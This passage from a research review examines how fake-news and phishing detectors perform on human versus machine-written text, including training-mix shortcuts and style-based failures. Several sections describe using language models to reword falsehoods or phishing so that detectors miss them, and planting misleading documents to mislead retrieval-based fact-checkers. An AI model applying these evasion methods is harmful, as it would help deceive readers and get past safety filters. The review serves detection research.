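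Su, Zhuo and colleagues don't report the repaired detectors' accuracy on human-written real news, which the repair may have reduced. The closest comparison in the later study suggests that it did. RoBERTa correctly classified 80.65% of human-written real articles when all the real news in training was human-written and half the fake news was machine-written. When ChatGPT's paraphrases made up half of the real news as well, that fell to 66.63%. The second detector wrongly flagged far fewer machine-written real articles, but it flagged a third of the human-written ones.

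### Training on one kind of writing and testing on the other

Su, Cardie and Nakov varied the training data, again using ChatGPT and celebrity news. They imagined three stages in the spread of language models. In the first, people write all the real news; in the second, ChatGPT writes half of it; in the third, ChatGPT writes all of it. For each stage they made five training sets, each half real and half fake, in which machines had written 0%, 33%, 50%, 67% or 100% of the fakes. They trained ten detectors on each set, for 50 configurations per stage.

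The simplest training set contained only human-written articles. RoBERTa Large, trained on this set, correctly classified 83.71% of human-written real articles, 77.85% of human-written fake ones, 79.93% of ChatGPT-written real ones and 85.43% of ChatGPT-written fake ones. It therefore distinguished real from fake news about as well in ChatGPT's articles as in human-written ones.

In the reverse comparison, the detector trained only on ChatGPT's real and fake news caught 99.51% of machine-written fakes but only 43.70% of human-written ones. A detector can raise its recall just by flagging more articles, so it helps to subtract the false-positive rate from recall. On that measure, the detector trained on human news scored 62 points on human news and 65 on machine news, while the one trained on machine news scored 29 on human news and 85 on machine news.

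The other detectors mostly did worse, but they also transferred better from human to machine writing than the reverse. After training on human-written news, the ten detectors caught between 58% and 85% of machine-written fakes, and eight caught a higher share of these than of human-written fakes. After training on machine-written news, they caught between 5% and 47% of human-written fakes.

### How origin becomes a shortcut

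Most of the other training sets gave the detectors a misleading clue. Suppose machines wrote a share *f* of the fake articles and a share *r* of the real ones, with equal numbers of each. Then:

share of machine-written articles that are fake = *f* / (*f* + *r*)

share of human-written articles that are fake = (1 − *f*) / (2 − *f* − *r*)

A detector can use an article's origin as a shortcut for judging whether it is fake only if *f* and *r* differ. In the first stage, for example, *r* is 0, so if *f* is above 0, every machine-written article in training is fake.

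The table shows RoBERTa Large's results for eight of the fifteen training mixes. The last four columns give the percentage of each group that it flagged as fake, which is the false-positive rate for real news and the recall for fake news.

| Real news in training | Fake news in training | What origin suggests | Human-written real | Human-written fake | Machine-written real | Machine-written fake |
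|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | Nothing | 16.3 | 77.9 | 20.1 | 85.4 |
| Human | Machine | Machine means fake | 2.5 | 12.1 | 80.2 | 99.8 |
| Half each | Human | Machine means real | 24.1 | 79.9 | 2.8 | 20.4 |
| Half each | Half each | Nothing | 33.4 | 84.0 | 13.2 | 99.3 |
| Half each | Machine | Human means real | 4.8 | 26.2 | 20.3 | 99.6 |
| Machine | Human | Human means fake | 71.0 | 92.2 | 5.3 | 4.4 |
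| Machine | One-third machine | Human means fake | 81.9 | 95.5 | 10.7 | 98.0 |
| Machine | Machine | Nothing | 14.6 | 43.7 | 14.3 | 99.5 |

In the mixed stage, the detector caught only 20.44% of machine-written fakes when all the fakes in its training data were human-written, and only 26.19% of human-written fakes when they were all machine-written. The direction of the bias thus depends on which kind of fake is missing from the training data.

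The results are most extreme in the last stage, where ChatGPT wrote all the real news and people wrote all the fakes. The detector then caught 4.41% of machine-written fakes and wrongly flagged 5.26% of machine-written real articles, so it could not tell the two apart. It was still somewhat more likely to flag a human-written article if the article was fake.

A moderate number of examples from the missing group was enough to change this. When a third of the training fakes were machine-written, recall on machine-written fakes rose from 4.41% to 98.04%, even though three-quarters of the machine-written articles in training were real. Similarly, in the first stage, RoBERTa caught 12.12% of human-written fakes when training included none and 68.79% when they made up a third of the training fakes. An unbalanced mix seems to harm detection much less than leaving a group out entirely, at least if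 the detector has seen the other articles by the same kind of author. Training in the last stage never included human-written real news, and the detector kept flagging most of it as fake until human-written fakes were also gone from training.

Su, Cardie and Nakov suggest that the jump to 98.04% may occur because truth is easier to recognise in machine-written news than in human news. But a detector trained on ChatGPT's real and fake news could instead have learned to recognise the prompt, because the two groups were written from different prompts. ChatGPT paraphrased complete articles to make the real news and invented the fakes from a headline and a summary. The fakes were shorter and varied less in length, and the researchers note that length might help to separate the two groups.

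This would also explain why transfer worked in only one direction. A detector that can separate machine-written real and fake news by length, or by some other trace of the prompt, may learn little about the stories, and the trace is useless on human-written news. Human-written real and fake articles had very similar lengths, so a detector trained on them had to rely on other differences, which also worked on ChatGPT's articles. The explanation fits the figures, but it still needs to be tested on real and fake news generated with the same prompt.

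### Which training mix to choose

Su, Cardie and Nakov recommend training only on human-written news when the share of machine-written articles in the incoming news is unknown. To make a detector perform equally well on real and fake news from both humans and machines, they advise using a smaller share of machine-written articles in training than in the news it will check. When the subject matter will change, they suggest adding some machine-written real and fake articles to the training data.

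Whether to train on human news alone depends on how much false alarms matter. Averaged over the four groups, the detector trained on an even mix was more accurate, at 84% against 82%. But the groups are rarely the same size. Suppose a monitor receives 1,000 articles, of which 700 are human-written real, 200 are machine-written real, and 50 each are human-written and machine-written fakes. At the rates in the table, the detector trained on human news would catch about 82 of the 100 fakes and wrongly flag 154 real articles. The one trained on the even mix would catch 92 and wrongly flag 260, which is about ten more false alarms for each additional fake caught.

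The even mix would produce fewer false alarms only if machines had written more than about 70% of the real news. Adjusting either detector's threshold would change these numbers, and the study doesn't compare the two at the same false-positive rate. So the calculations support the recommendation only for a monitor who receives mostly human-written news.

The advice about new subjects rests on the political news, which differed from the stories the detectors were trained on. After training on human-written celebrity news, RoBERTa Large correctly classified 31.44% of human-written real political articles, 52 points below its accuracy on celebrity news. After training on the even mix, it lost only 44 points, but it had started lower, so its accuracy on the political articles fell further, to 22.16%. The mix did improve results on political news for the other three groups. For example, it raised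 recall on human-written fakes from 61.86% to 78.35%.

The choice of text model mattered more here than the mix of training data. With the same human training data, the base version of RoBERTa correctly classified 77.84% of the human-written real political articles, and the base version of ELECTRA 90.72%. Both caught fewer human-written fakes than RoBERTa Large, so neither outperformed it on both real and fake articles. A developer who tested only on celebrity news would have missed the differences on real political articles, because all three models correctly classified 84% to 87% of real celebrity articles.

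### Does the result hold for other models?

Two follow-up studies used newer generators. *Detection of Human and Machine-Authored Fake News in Urdu* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to paraphrase both the real and the fake articles in four Urdu collections, with the same five prompts for both. Every human article had a machine-written counterpart with the same label, so a detector could not use an article's origin or prompt to tell whether it was real or fake.

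They compared a single classifier that sorted articles into all four groups with a pair of classifiers, one for origin and one for truth. The pair did better on every collection. On the four collections combined, the pair was 87% accurate, compared with 81% for the single classifier. The pair's F1 was 0.91 for human-written fake articles, 0.85 for human-written real, 0.88 for machine-written fake and 0.83 for machine-written real. These scores count a mistake about origin as an error, so the truth classifier alone must have done at least as well. Machine authorship therefore made little difference when the training data included all four groups.

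One detector relied on a different shortcut, article length. In two of the collections, the fake items were about three times as long as the real ones, and a detector trained on one of these labelled nearly all the longer articles in other collections fake, whoever had written them. Results across collections were generally poor. A detector trained on the third collection correctly classified 32% of the articles in the fourth, where guessing among four groups would give 25%. Some of the "human" text is also questionable. The whole third collection was translated from English with Google Translate, and most of the fakes in the second were translations, while its real news was originally written in Urdu.

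Ali and colleagues didn't train a detector on human news alone and then test it on machine news, so their study can't confirm the one-way transfer. *MegaFake* (Wang, Ng and colleagues, 2024) ran that test in both directions. It also used GossipCop and PolitiFact, with machine news generated by Llama and GLM, a Chinese model.

Detectors failed to transfer in either direction. Six BERT-type detectors trained on human-written celebrity news classified the machine-written version correctly 47% to 49% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When trained on machine-written news and tested on human-written news, they scored 50% to 52%. For political news, the range was 48% to 57%. Larger language models fine-tuned for the task scored about 61% on political news, but only because they labeled almost everything real. Llama 3.1, for example, caught 0.7% of the human-written political fakes.

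Wang and colleagues think the two kinds of deception differ. In their data, human-written fake news had shorter sentences and more emotional words, while machine-written fake news imitated the formal prose of journalism. That may partly explain the result, but the labels also differ. One of their four kinds of machine-written "fake" news consists partly of true stories that a model was told to rewrite in a sensational or emotional tone without changing the content. Judging from the published counts, such stories make up about a quarter of the celebrity news labelled fake. A detector that had learned something about truth from human-written news would classify them as real, and the test would count that as an error.

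Another result in the same paper is hard to reconcile with the failure. DeBERTa, trained on 2,000 *MegaFake* articles, reached an F1 of 0.90 on about 3,000 articles from a 2024 study by Su and colleagues. If those articles include human-written celebrity news, like the articles Su, Cardie and Nakov used, the detector should have performed at about chance on much of the set and couldn't have scored so high. The composition of the training or test data might explain the discrepancy.

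*MegaFake* therefore shows that the one-way result depends on how the researchers made and labelled the machine text, but it doesn't refute that result. In other studies, detectors trained on human news miss more falsehoods when a machine has reworded them.

The original experiment was also limited to machine text from the ChatGPT of 2023. All the training data and the larger test set were celebrity gossip, in which false stories may resemble one another more than false stories about war or medicine do. The political test set had only 97 articles in each of three groups, plus 194 real articles written by humans. With 97 articles, a recall of 78% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so modest differences between detectors on political news could be due to chance.

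ChatGPT also took the subject of every fake from a human fake. A detector trained on human news may recognise a familiar kind of rumour, such as a celebrity break-up, without detecting anything deceptive in ChatGPT's version. The test would have been easier still if some human fakes were in the training set and ChatGPT's versions of the same stories were in the test set. This overlap can't fully explain the result, because it would have helped just as much in the other direction, where transfer was poor. The detector would get no such help if a propagandist had a model invent new stories on new subjects.

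The newest generator in any of these experiments is GPT-4o, from 2024. Researchers have also been slow to move to other news collections. *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News* (October 2026) still used 7,916 articles from GossipCop and 450 from PolitiFact, along with a third collection of mainly political news. Like earlier work, it treats sensational rewrites as unreliable during training, even when the original story was true.

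## Why do studies disagree on whether machine-written falsehoods are harder to detect?

In Su, Cardie and Nakov's tests, a detector trained on human-written celebrity news caught 85% of ChatGPT's fakes and 78% of human ones. Several other studies found machine-written falsehoods harder to catch. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared. When a language model rewrites a human falsehood in calm prose, detectors that treat a sensational style as a sign of falsehood miss more of it. The effect is small for detectors trained on celebrity gossip, such as the one Su, Cardie and Nakov used. Some studies tested only false items, so their results can't show whether a detector got worse at telling true from false or just flagged fewer items as false.

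### Studies that found machine text harder to detect

In an early test, Jiawei Zhou's team at Georgia Tech had GPT-3 write 500 news items and social media posts based on human-written falsehoods about Covid-19. According to AIhub's *Understanding AI-generated misinformation and evaluating algorithmic and human solutions*, an existing detector called COVID-Twitter-BERT missed 27 of the machine texts (94.6% recall) but only two of the human ones (99.6%). Zhou attributes the difference to the machine texts being more complex, mixing facts with falsehoods and containing fewer of the keywords that detectors look for. The human texts were also easier for the detector to catch because it had been trained on one of the collections they came from.

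Chen and Shu tested how well people and prompted language models detect human-written falsehoods and ChatGPT's versions of them. Ten crowd workers labelled each item as factual or not, without looking anything up. GPT-4 did the same with a simple prompt. The table gives recall for three kinds of machine version: a paraphrase, a rewrite in a serious style, and an article that ChatGPT wrote from only the opening sentences.

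| Judge and subject | Human original | Paraphrase | Serious rewrite | Written from opening sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, politics | 40.7% | 38.4% | 24.2% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4, politics | 48.6% | 41.7% | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4, Covid-19 | 52.7% | 47.3% | 46.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4, celebrity gossip | 3.8% | 4.6% | 5.3% | 5.1% |

The serious rewrites of political items were clearly harder for both people and GPT-4 to detect. The smaller differences for Covid-19 are uncertain because that set had only 86 items, so six percentage points is about five items. On gossip, GPT-4 rated nearly every item as true, whoever had written it, so its detection rate had almost no room to fall.

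In *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023) used GPT-3.5 to rewrite the fake test articles in the style of mainstream news and the real ones in the style of tabloids. They then ran 13 detectors on PolitiFact and GossipCop, which also appear in earlier experiments, and on LUN, a collection whose unreliable articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The table shows macro F1 before and after restyling for three of the detectors and for the researchers' own, SheepDog.

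| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on each collection | 0.87 → 0.76 | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.52 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.70 → 0.42 | 0.56 → 0.40 | 0.80 → 0.60 |
| LLaMA2-13B, prompted | 0.63 → 0.33 | 0.54 → 0.26 | 0.71 → 0.33 |
| SheepDog, trained on each collection | 0.88 → 0.81 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.93 → 0.86 |

The paper's headline figure, a fall of 38 points, comes from LLaMA2-13B, a prompted language model, on LUN. The largest fall for a trained detector was 32 points. GPT-3.5 had rewritten both the real and the fake articles, so these falls measure the effect of a misleading style rather than of machine authorship. They are also close to a worst case, because the style of every article pointed to the wrong answer.

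The most recent rewriting test used newer models. In *Vulnerability of Fake News Detectors under Flagship LLM Laundering*, Mehdiyev (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rewrite 1,000 false articles from 2016 and 2017. Three language models judged whether each rewrite kept the false claim, and 906 articles kept it in all three versions. Mehdiyev then tested how well four detectors trained on human-written news could separate these articles from 906 real, human-written ones. The table gives F1 for the fake class.

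| Detector | Human originals | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.977 | 0.857 | 0.916 | 0.856 |
| Support vector machine on word counts | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.975 | 0.955 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.987 | 0.908 | 0.929 | 0.857 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.985 | 0.894 | 0.738 | 0.863 |

Every detector did worse on every model's rewrites, but no single model's rewrites were the hardest for all four detectors. Mehdiyev concludes that larger detectors are no safer and calls DeBERTa the largest of the four, but by the paper's own count RoBERTa is larger, with 355 million parameters against 304 million. The scores on the original articles may also be too high, because Mehdiyev kept the rewrites out of the training data but doesn't say whether the originals were kept out too.

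*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (Das and Dodge, 2025) also found that detectors had more trouble with paraphrased fake news than with human-written text. Two other studies tested language models as judges. *Can LLMs identify the Disinformation they create?* (Nichani, Siddiqui and colleagues) used Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3 8B to reword true and false posts about Covid-19, then prompted both models to pick out the false ones. For *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran a competition at Penn State University in which 110 people used language models to create 252 fake stories. GPT-4o and 84 other people then tried to tell these stories from real news.

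The next table puts the main results side by side.

| Study | Machine text | Detector | Measure | Human falsehoods | Machine falsehoods | True items in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou's team, in AIhub | GPT-3 texts based on human falsehoods | COVID-Twitter-BERT | Recall | 99.6% | 94.6% | None |
| Chen and Shu | ChatGPT's serious rewrites, politics | People | Recall | 40.7% | 24.2% | None |
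| Chen and Shu | ChatGPT's serious rewrites, gossip | GPT-4 | Recall | 3.8% | 5.3% | None |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 restyling, LUN | RoBERTa | Macro F1 | 0.82 | 0.52 | Restyled as tabloid stories |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-3.5 restyling, gossip | RoBERTa | Macro F1 | 0.74 | 0.71 | Restyled as tabloid stories |
| Mehdiyev | Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrites | DeBERTa | F1 for fakes | 0.985 | 0.738 | Human-written |
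| Nichani and colleagues | Gemini 1.5 Flash's serious rewrites | Gemini 1.5 Flash | F1 for fakes | 0.65 | 0.37 | Rewritten the same way |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Stories people made with 2024 models | GPT-4o | Recall | Not tested | About 60% | Real news |
| Su, Cardie and Nakov | ChatGPT's fakes, gossip | RoBERTa trained on human news | Recall | 77.9% | 85.4% | Human-written and paraphrased |

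### Rewritten or invented, and did the claim survive?

In Chen and Shu's political set, GPT-4's recall fell by 7 points for paraphrases, 14 for serious rewrites and 27 for articles written from the opening sentences. The drop grew as ChatGPT contributed more. But when ChatGPT had only the opening sentences, it had to make up the rest of the story, so GPT-4 was judging different content as well as a different style.

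People did even worse on some texts that had no human original. They caught 21.8% of the falsehoods that ChatGPT invented freely, and 9.6% of the news it wrote when the researchers asked only for a piece of news. The errors in the news pieces were details such as dates, names and quotations, which readers would have to look up to check. Because there was no comparable human text, neither figure shows that machine authorship made the falsehoods harder to spot. Invention doesn't always make detection harder either, since ChatGPT also made up much of the text in Su, Cardie and Nakov's fakes.

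A rewrite can also lose the falsehood, in which case a detector is right not to flag the text, but the study counts a miss. ChatGPT's version of the Obama story weakened a flat assertion into a hypothetical. In Zhou's experiment, GPT-3's text occasionally cast doubt on the claim it was supposed to repeat. One human original claimed that masks don't work, but GPT-3's post on the subject ended by recommending them. The gap in that experiment is 25 texts out of 500, so a few dozen texts like that one could account for it.

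Mehdiyev's check on the claims is therefore an improvement, although the judges were language models, two of which had also written the rewrites. The judges accepted at least 99% of each model's output, so claims lost in rewriting can't explain much of the fall in that study. Automatic measures of similarity are weaker evidence. Das and Dodge found paraphrases that scored high on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, even though their sentiment had changed.

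### What the detector had learned

RoBERTa lost 3 points on restyled gossip and 30 on restyled articles from LUN. The detector and the restyling method were the same, so the difference came from the collections of articles. Wu and colleagues explain that the satire, hoaxes and propaganda in LUN each have a distinctive style, and a detector trained on them can do well by learning that style. Gossip reads much the same whether it is true or false, so a detector trained on it has less style to rely on.

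This explains much of the disagreement between studies of trained detectors. On celebrity gossip, the detectors that Wu and colleagues tested lost only 3 to 6 points, and Su, Cardie and Nakov's did slightly better on machine text. Trained detectors had large losses mostly on politics, propaganda and hyperpartisan news. *MegaFake* is an exception because its detectors failed to transfer even on gossip, but some of its "fake" stories were true stories in a sensational style. The explanation doesn't cover prompted models, which weren't trained on any of these collections but still lost 9 to 28 points on the restyled gossip.

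SheepDog is the best evidence that style causes the losses. For every training article, Wu and colleagues had a language model write a sober version and a sensational one. They then trained RoBERTa to give all three the same verdict, by adding a penalty to its usual loss:

style loss = ½ · [*D*(sober version, original) + *D*(sensational version, original)]

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two predictions are identical and grows as they differ more. The method penalizes a detector for changing its verdict when only the tone changes. It raised macro F1 on restyled LUN articles from 0.52 to 0.86. When the researchers removed only the extra versions, the score fell back to 0.53.

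Learning GPT-3.5's prose can't be the main reason for SheepDog's result, even though GPT-3.5 wrote both the training versions and the test articles, because training on versions by LLaMA2 still gave 0.82. SheepDog was also robust to style without doing worse than RoBERTa on the unaltered articles.

It is less clear which features of style matter. Das and Dodge point to changes in sentiment. But in Mehdiyev's data, Claude's rewrites were more negative than the originals and Gemini's were close to neutral, and both reduced detection. *From Generation to Detection* reports that machine-written fake headlines are more negative than real ones, while *A linguistic comparison between human- and AI-generated content* describes machine-written misinformation in Portuguese as more positive than human writing. A change in sentiment may explain why one detector fails on one model's text, but it probably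 doesn't explain the general pattern.

Mehdiyev argues that each detector fails on whichever model changes the features it relies on. All three models shortened sentences by 26% to 32% and roughly halved the exclamation marks, which would make hyperpartisan articles look more like newswire. However, the study didn't test which features the detectors used, and one of its measurements suggests another possible explanation. The human fakes had about 0.5 quotation marks per 1,000 tokens, against 14 in Claude's versions. News articles often quote people, so the originals may have used typographic quotation marks that the software didn't count. If so, DeBERTa could have been reacting partly to punctuation. Converting all the marks to one form and rerunning the test would help check this.

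The make-up of the training data can also make machine-written fakes look easy to catch. *Exploring the Deceptive Power of LLM-Generated Fake News* (2024) reports that detection improved significantly when the training data left out human-written fakes. It explains that machine-written fakes resemble real news more closely than human-written ones do, so a detector trained on all three kinds confuses them. Without the human-written fakes, the detector could rely on machine style to tell fake news from real.

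*Detecting Fake News in the Era of Language Models* (Sabri, Hettiarachchi and Ranasinghe, 2025) compared eight models on telling apart real news, human-written fakes and machine-written fakes. Separating the two kinds of fake shows which one a detector misses. However, the task has no class for machine-written real news, so a detector can identify the machine-written fakes by recognising machine-written text, without judging whether it is false.

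### How much do detectors lose on human text alone?

Detectors also struggle with kinds of unfamiliar text other than machine writing. In *An Experimental Comparison of the Most Popular Approaches to Fake News Detection*, Dell'Oglio, Bondielli and colleagues (2026) tested 12 methods on ten existing collections that contained no deliberately generated fakes. DeBERTa averaged an F1 of 0.83 when its training and test data came from the same collection, but about 0.54 when they came from different collections, judging from the published group averages. This loss of almost 30 points is as large as RoBERTa's loss on restyled LUN articles and larger than most of the other losses from rewriting.

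So some of the apparent difficulty with machine text is ordinary distribution shift. Mehdiyev's articles came from ISOT, one of the ten collections. Nearly every trained method scored between 0.96 and 1.0 on ISOT, yet DeBERTa trained on it averaged only about 0.47 on the other nine. ISOT's fakes evidently have quirks that make them easy to recognize and that the other collections lack. An F1 of 0.738 on Claude's rewrites is much lower than 0.985, but higher than a detector trained on ISOT would typically score on most human-written news from another source. The comparison is rough, since the two studies used different versions of DeBERTa.

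A loss of 25 points from rewriting is still serious, because a rewrite changes mainly the wording, while moving to another collection changes the subject, period, publishers and labelling rules. A propagandist can also have a text rewritten, but has no control over which collection the detector was trained on.

The difference between articles and short posts seems to matter less than one might expect. In tests by Dell'Oglio and colleagues, DeBERTa averaged about 0.53 when trained on articles and tested on collections that include short texts, and about 0.55 when trained on those collections and tested on articles. These averages don't support their conclusion that detectors trained on articles transfer better to short texts than the reverse. The two formats also differed little in Zhou's experiment, where half of GPT-3's texts were news items and half were posts, and the 27 misses consisted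 of 13 news items and 14 posts.

### Did the detector get worse or just flag less?

A study that reports only recall can't answer this, and F1 can hide how much recall has fallen. If a test has equal numbers of true and false items, the recall *r* and false-positive rate *f* are related to the published scores as follows:

accuracy = (*r* + 1 − *f*) / 2

F1 for fakes = 2*r* / (*r* + 1 + *f*)

Mehdiyev used the same real articles in every test, so each detector's false-positive rate stayed the same. DeBERTa's F1 score of 0.985 on the human originals means its false-positive rate was at most about 3% and its recall at least 97%. Its F1 score of 0.738 on Claude's rewrites then puts recall at about 59% or 60%, so it missed about two in five of the rewritten falsehoods. The 25-point fall in F1 therefore corresponds to a fall of nearly 40 points in recall.

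That study left the real articles in their human-written form, so it can't show how the detectors would judge true articles written by a machine. Nichani and colleagues rewrote both true and false posts, and checked a balanced sample of 800 posts by hand for errors added by the rewording. On the human posts, Gemini had an accuracy of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.65, which works out to a recall of about 52% and a false-positive rate of about 8%. On its own serious rewrites, its accuracy was 0.61 and its F1 was 0.37, which works out to a recall of about 23% and a false-positive rate of about 1%.

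Gemini therefore flagged far fewer posts, both true and false. Serious prose made false posts look true, but it also reduced false alarms on true posts. The difference between recall and the false-positive rate halved, from 44 points to 22, so Gemini had also become worse at telling true posts from false ones. A lower threshold might recover some of the lost recall, but not all of it. These rates are estimates from rounded scores, and at least one other entry in the same table must be a misprint, because no classifier could have that accuracy and that F1 on a balanced sample.

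Chen and Shu's results could reflect the same shift, which their test couldn't detect because it had no true items. The crowd workers may have found serious prose more believable in general. If they would also have accepted more true stories in that style, their overall accuracy might have fallen much less than their recall.

How suspicious people are also depends on what they expect. Participants at Penn State knew they were looking for fakes. They caught about 60%, but they also called many real stories fake, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues attribute to the warning. The difference between that 60% and the 24% in Chen and Shu's study therefore doesn't show that people improved. People can't use authorship as a clue either. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), participants made 2,318 judgments on news from six families of models and couldn't tell machine writing from human writing.

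### Can a prompted language model close the gap?

In principle, a language model can judge a claim against facts learned in training and ignore the style. Prompted models perform better than trained detectors when the source of the human text changes. In Dell'Oglio and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-32B, a 2025 model, averaged about 0.73 across the ten collections without any examples. DeBERTa, a trained detector, averaged 0.60 when it was trained on nine collections and tested on the tenth. It scored 0.83, higher than Qwen, when it was trained on data from the same collection it was tested on.

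Part of Qwen's advantage may come from training on the original stories and the fact-checks, since the ten collections cover 2007 to 2021. Giving it labelled examples from another collection didn't help and sometimes made it perform worse. Dell'Oglio and colleagues switched off its step-by-step reasoning, so the result probably understates what a current model can do.

The older prompted models did badly on rewritten text. GPT-3.5 lost 27 points on restyled PolitiFact articles, while RoBERTa lost 11. LLaMA2 scored 0.26 on restyled gossip articles. Labelling every article fake would score about 0.33 on a balanced test, so LLaMA2 must have been wrong more often than right. Evidently, a model can treat a sober tone as a sign of truth even if it was never trained on labelled news, presumably because it learned that association from its general training data.

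Step-by-step reasoning raises recall but doesn't remove the gap. When Chen and Shu asked GPT-4 to think step by step, its recall rose from 48.6% to 62.6% on human-written political falsehoods and from 34.8% to 53.6% on the serious rewrites, narrowing the gap from about 14 points to 9. For Covid-19, recall rose even more, to 81.0% and 73.3%, but the gap stayed about the same size. The test included no true items, so some of these gains could again come from a greater tendency to label any text false.

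Trained detectors are often biased against machine prose. Su and colleagues, for example, found that accurate paraphrases by ChatGPT set off false alarms. The prompted models in Nichani and colleagues' study instead tended to accept machine prose as true. Each also did worse on its own rewrites than on the other model's. Across the two kinds of rewrite, Gemini's F1 scores were 0.49 and 0.37 on its own text, and 0.54 and 0.44 on Llama's. Llama's scores were 0.30 and 0.19 on its own text, and 0.32 and 0.23 on Gemini's. The differences are small, but all four are in the same direction, which would be consistent with models being more likely to accept their own wording. If newer models do this too, a platform shouldn't rely on one model to check text it may have written.

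In a Penn State study, GPT-4o was on average 68% better than people at recognizing real news, but no better at recognizing fake news. Wang, Zhang and colleagues think it had an advantage on the real stories because its training data included recent online news. That data couldn't include a story somebody had just made up, and not having seen a story before is weak evidence that it is false, because most genuine news is also new.

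Looking up evidence should help, because a search for the claim returns the same sources however the text is worded. The small test by Schuster and colleagues, with one volunteer who could consult sources and one who couldn't, suggests that looking up evidence helps people. None of the comparisons above measures how much it helps language models. Dell'Oglio and colleagues left search out because they couldn't have separated its mistakes from the model's.

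Wei and colleagues warn that an attacker can also make a fact-checking system reach the wrong verdict by planting misleading documents where it searches. The search may also find nothing useful about a local event or a claim that nobody has checked yet. To measure how much retrieval helps, researchers could take true and false stories about events after a current model's training ended, have another model rewrite all of them, and test the first model as a detector on both versions, with and without search. Comparing recall and false alarms in the four conditions would show whether evidence closes the gap between the original and rewritten versions or just raises both scores, as reasoning did for GPT-4 on Covid-19.

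## Does the pattern hold for phishing emails and fake reviews?

In the most thorough experiment on news, detectors trained on human writing also worked on ChatGPT's, but not vice versa. Research on phishing emails and fake reviews doesn't clearly show the same pattern. Most phishing detectors do worse on machine-written phishing, and published tests of whether detectors trained on machine-written phishing work on human-written phishing are hard to find. For reviews, researchers have tested both directions, but the results conflict and the most detailed figures are unreliable.

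### Which phishing cues does fluent writing remove?

*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of phishing detectors, begins with a typical lure: "Your Paypall account has been suspended; please verify it within 30 minutes." It contains a misspelled company name, an invented problem, a request and a deadline. A full email would also have a link and a sender's address. Older filters could use all of these features, but a language model's fluency affects only some of them.

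| Cue | What fluent machine writing does to it |
|---|---|
| Misspellings, bad grammar, odd formatting | Mostly removes it |
| Urgency, threats, claims of authority | Leaves it in place, but models also make harmless emails more persuasive |
| Requests to log in, click or send information | Changes the wording; the scam still needs the victim to do something |
| Links and attachments | Doesn't change where a link leads or what a file contains |
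| Sender's address and other header data | Has no effect |

Spelling and grammar errors used to be very useful for detecting phishing emails. Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, cite an earlier classifier that looked for such errors and reached 97% accuracy. Their own system corrects misspellings before its classifier processes the email, to counter attackers who misspell words deliberately. As a result, the classifier also can't depend on misspellings, which language models remove.

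Machine-written phishing also resembles ordinary email in its content. *A Lightweight Defense Mechanism against Next Generation of Phishing Emails* (2026) generated phishing emails with commercial models, including OpenAI's and DeepSeek's, and found that they were more similar to legitimate email than older phishing was.

### Testing phishing detectors on machine-written emails

Kulal and colleagues trained classifiers on 24,000 phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and 96,000 legitimate emails from the energy company Enron. The classifiers reached 94.26% accuracy and an F1 score of 84.39% on later human-written emails. Kulal and colleagues then tested them on phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama, and concluded that the classifiers were resilient to these emails.

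That conclusion would fit the news result, but the training data allow another explanation. All the legitimate emails came from Enron between 1997 and 2002, and all the phishing emails were newer. A classifier could do well by learning what Enron's staff wrote about and flagging everything else, including any email from ChatGPT. Testing it on harmless machine-written emails would show whether it did this.

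In other tests, detectors were less accurate on machine-written or machine-rephrased messages. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested detectors on traditional phishing emails and on versions rephrased by a language model. According to *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), accuracy fell substantially on the rephrased versions for Gmail's spam filter, Apache SpamAssassin, Proofpoint and simple classifiers such as logistic regression. Kulal and colleagues also cite a study in which a spam detector's accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT.

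The broadest comparison is by Chen and colleagues, who ran ten existing detectors on public collections of human and machine text. They scored each detector by its Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. If a test has equal numbers of phishing and harmless emails, and a detector has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, then:

MCC = (*r* − *f*) / √[(*r* + *f*)(2 − *r* − *f*)]

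Nine of the ten detectors scored lower on machine text. SecureNet, the best on human text, fell from 0.7791 to 0.5276. On a balanced test, that would be like the error rate on each class rising from 11% to 24%. Only Phishing Email Agent improved, from 0.2174 to 0.2749, but both scores are poor.

This is an imperfect test of transfer from human to machine writing. Chen and colleagues used the detectors as released, and developers had designed some of them with machine-written phishing in mind. The human and machine texts also came from different collections, so the researchers caution that ordinary distribution shift could explain part of the gap.

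Their analysis of persuasion suggests why machine text might be harder to classify. They used a model to score every message for 21 pairings of persuasion principles, such as authority combined with liking. In human text, phishing scored higher than harmless messages on all the pairings they report. In machine text, phishing scored significantly higher on only two and significantly lower on 12. Machine-written phishing was more persuasive than human phishing, but for most pairings the difference between machine and human text was even larger in harmless messages. A detector that treats warmth or authority as suspicious will therefore have trouble telling machine-written phishing from harmless machine-written email.

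Explicit requests mattered more than general style in whether PhishingV3, a commercial detector, caught machine-written phishing. Chen and colleagues compared the emails that both SecureNet and PhishingV3 caught with those that only SecureNet caught. Depending on the generator, urgent language was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the emails PhishingV3 missed, and mentions of logins or accounts were 17 to 34 points less common. The two groups did not differ significantly in conversational wording.

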